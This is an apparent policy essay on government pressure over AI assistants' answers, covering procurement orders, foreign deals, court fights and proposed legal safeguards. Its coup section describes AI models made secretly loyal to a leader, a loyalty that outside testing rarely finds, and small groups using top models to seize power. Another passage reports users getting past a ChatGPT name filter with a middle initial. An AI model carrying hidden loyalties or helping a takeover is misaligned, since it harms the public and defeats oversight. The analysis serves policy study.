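In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "preventing woke AI in the federal government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", as the Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) explains. Contracts must let an agency charge the supplier for removing a model that breaks these terms. A supplier can meet part of the requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specification or test results. In December 2025 the White House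 budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into their contracts.

As written, the order asks for what most users want, but administration officials decide which answers are ideological. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes the order, expects officials to treat the administration's views on climate change, gender and discrimination as neutral.

It also distinguishes two ways a company might comply. The company could block a subject with a filter, which users notice. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not answer questions about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, although adding a middle initial got round the block. The company could instead steer the model's answers on the subject by writing an instruction into the system prompt, telling the model to treat certain documents as authoritative, or training it on slanted articles. The user then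 reads a fluent reply with no sign that anything is missing. Pan and Xu found the same kind of omission in Chinese models.

The Brennan Center warns that such changes would spread to the public, because a student and a government scientist may use the same model. Whether they spread depends on how the company builds its products. A developer can keep a separate version for official customers, as with Claude Gov. Changing that version's system prompt affects only government users, while changing the pretraining data affects everyone. A small developer that cannot afford two models has more reason to give everyone the government's version.

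In August 2025, the Brennan Center had no example of a company that had changed its model's answers. It conceded that the order gives suppliers latitude, allows for technical limits and makes exceptions for national security. Some companies may describe their models as neutral and change nothing. But the order still creates a standing threat. If one embarrassing answer spreads online, an official can point to a contract clause, and the company may find it cheaper to adjust the model than to go to court.

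China regulates AI assistants' answers much more directly than the United States does, through rules that apply to services for the public. An American company that ignores the July 2025 order can still sell to everyone except the federal government. The Pentagon dispute narrowed that difference for a while, because Hegseth's announcement also affected private customers.

Pressure can also come through a private deal with a foreign state. For example, a monarchy might offer to buy access to an American assistant for its whole population if the developer makes the assistant avoid discussing the royal succession and speak well of the government's record.

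| | American purchasing order | Chinese content rules | Private deal with a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Suppliers to federal agencies | Services offered to the public | One developer, in one country |
| Can outsiders read the rule? | Yes | Yes, though not every instruction to a company | Only if a party publishes it |
| Cost of refusing | Federal contracts | The right to operate | One large customer |
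| What a user may notice | Probably nothing | Refusals, and sometimes missing facts | Nothing, unless the developer discloses it |

The developer could reply that an adapted assistant is better for the monarchy's citizens than none, and sometimes that would be true. The assistant could at least tell users when it has left something out and why. The developer should also make the change in the system prompt for that country, not in the shared weights, or users elsewhere might receive the monarchy's view of itself.

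### Models loyal to a leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a worse danger than slant, which is that AI could help a leader rule illegally. Such a leader needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems that obeyed the leader did this work, far fewer people would need to cooperate.

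AI could help a person or small group seize power in three ways. A head of state could openly have military and government AI systems built to obey the leader personally. Someone with access to a developer could make its models secretly loyal to them, which testing from the outside rarely finds. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

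A rough calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs 50 officers to cooperate, and each would do so with a probability of 95 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is:

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

If obedient software replaces 45 of them, only five people could refuse, and the chance that none does rises to $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a coup can survive some refusals. Even so, replacing people with obedient software makes a coup more likely to succeed.

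The argument needs several assumptions:

- AI has to be capable of the work, including the use of force or the defeat of people who use it.
- The government has to hand over that work without keeping enough people who could stop it.
- The loyalty has to hold in situations that training did not cover.
- Courts, other parts of the armed forces and rivals with their own AI have to be too slow or too weak to respond.

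The first assumption becomes more plausible each year. Governments decide for themselves whether the second holds. Both uses that Anthropic refused are relevant to it, because autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might disobey and mass surveillance identifies citizens who might resist. Developers cannot yet meet the third reliably, since their models still depart from published specifications, but this offers little reassurance because models trained to obey the law have the same weakness.

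The dangerous systems in this scenario are those inside ministries and armed forces, and an assistant for the public plays a small part. But the same few companies supply both kinds of system, and a loyalty planted in a shared base model could end up in both.

Identical copies can also work against a usurper, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in all 45 posts at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to require that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders check for secret loyalties. The government would then depend on software that can refuse its orders, which is the feature the Pentagon objected to in Claude. Officials could more easily accept a refusal based on a statute than one based on a company's policy, which is another reason for Congress to write the limits.

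### Protectionism, retaliation, speech and competition

Officials can use security reviews as a pretext for favouring domestic companies, and the American commerce secretary has already used government test results to argue against foreign AI. A partial remedy is to require evidence about the particular product and to ask the same questions of domestic ones. In 2026, though, the company harmed was an American one, Anthropic. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* observed that the Pentagon had not designated DeepSeek as it had Anthropic, and that DeepSeek's American downloads rose 20 per cent in one day after OpenAI's deal. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Pentagon had already banned DeepSeek from its own systems, but that ban did not go as far as Hegseth's announcement that contractors must stop all business with Anthropic.

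Retaliation is a harder problem for the United States than for most countries, because it exports so many assistants. A French official who applied the CFIUS method to an American assistant could honestly rate both threat capability and vulnerability as high. The American government can compel the developer, and in June 2026 it cut off allies within hours. American staff approve the updates, which French offices install automatically. Washington could not call the official's rating protectionism without rejecting the method it uses itself.

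A fair standard is therefore one that a country would accept if others applied it to its own companies. It would favour remedies that foreign customers can also use, such as hosting a fixed copy or inspecting the update log, over bans. The objection is weaker for countries with no assistants to export, which may regulate more strictly because nobody can retaliate in kind.

Speech rights also limit what a government can do. A rule about an assistant's answers restricts what developers may publish and what users may read. FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association, which disagree about much else, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in California (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). A rule about ownership, such as the TikTok law, can work without restricting opinions, but it does not help a domestic company whose government dislikes its model's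 answers.

Such a company has to prove retaliation, and the outcome is uncertain. The two courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but disagreed about whether that advocacy caused the government's actions. Lin could rely on angry posts and a memorandum that complained about the press. A more careful official would write only about contract terms and leave no such evidence.

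Competition, which some people would rely on alone, protects the public better than it restrains the state. If one assistant slants its answers, users can compare it with another and switch, but a government that wants a surveillance tool needs only one willing supplier. In a hypothetical case, four companies face the same government pressure, and each gives in with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The chance that at least one resists, leaving the public an alternative, is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94 per cent. The government has the same chance of finding at least one company that gives in. Hegseth correctly told Anthropic in February that the department "had many other vendors to choose from".

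Competition also fails as a safeguard if the companies' decisions are linked. The government could defeat it with one order to every American developer, or by punishing the first company if that scares the other three into complying. And users can switch assistants to avoid a slant only if they notice it. Competition is worth protecting, but legal safeguards are needed too.

### Safeguards for a security regime

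The first safeguard should be a limit on the government's influence over content. A statute could forbid agencies to use contracts, licences, security reviews or threats to make a developer favour a viewpoint in an assistant sold to the public. An agency could still specify how its own copy behaves, as any customer can, but it would have to publish the specification. The government could also still ban tampering and undisclosed foreign access. Some cases will be disputed. For example, an instruction to rely on official statistics may be sensible in a tax office's assistant but propaganda in one sold to the public.

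Courts have to be able to stop an abuse before the damage is done. The 2018 law lets a company ask the D.C. Circuit for review within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252, as Duffy notes, requires no notice to the company and allows only very limited review. Even the 2018 law's better procedure was slow. Anthropic filed on 9 March, and the judges ruled 200 days later. The 180 days the department had given itself to remove Claude began on 5 March and ended more than three weeks before the ruling.

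In April the judges declined to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. They described what the company stood to lose as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", which left out the effect on other developers, who might now hesitate to refuse government demands. Congress could make such an order lapse after, say, 60 days unless a judge confirms it, and require officials to hear the company first except in a real emergency. Judges would still defer to the government on military matters, but they should rely more on evidence when deciding whether a supplier can switch off a model remotely.

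If the government published its orders to AI companies, courts and the public could examine them. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions publicly, but Anthropic received the supporting documents only after it had sued. The June 2026 export order reached the company as a letter. A published order should state its legal basis, the control point it affects, the change it requires and the date it expires. Officials could keep intelligence sources in a secret annex that a judge and the relevant committees of Congress can read. The annex should never contain the required change, because the government could then steer an assistant in secret while appearing to comply with the publication requirement.

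An audit body should not answer to officials who want something from the company it audits. Michael negotiated the contract, lost patience and then wrote the risk assessment. The department's rules call for an assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, and the department conceded in court that it had made procedural errors. An independent engineer could have checked within days whether Anthropic had access to deployed models. CAISI has the skills to do this but answers to the commerce secretary. Congress could place the auditors in the legislative branch, as it does the Government Accountability Office, and give them fixed terms and the right to publish. The auditors should examine the government's requests to a developer as well as the developer's own changes.

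Finally, the state should help keep several assistants in business. Agencies could buy from at least two developers that train their own models, and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve. Congress could forbid officials from punishing a supplier through its other customers, which was the most damaging part of Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon could still reject any product it dislikes, and the supplier would still be able to refuse its demands.

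Most of these rules bind only an executive willing to obey them. Trump did not enforce the TikTok law for a year. An official who means to abuse control of an assistant may ignore a publication rule too, and a court order takes effect only if somebody carries it out. Competing suppliers and copies that run on users' own machines offer protection that depends less on officials' restraint, because no order to one company can change them all.
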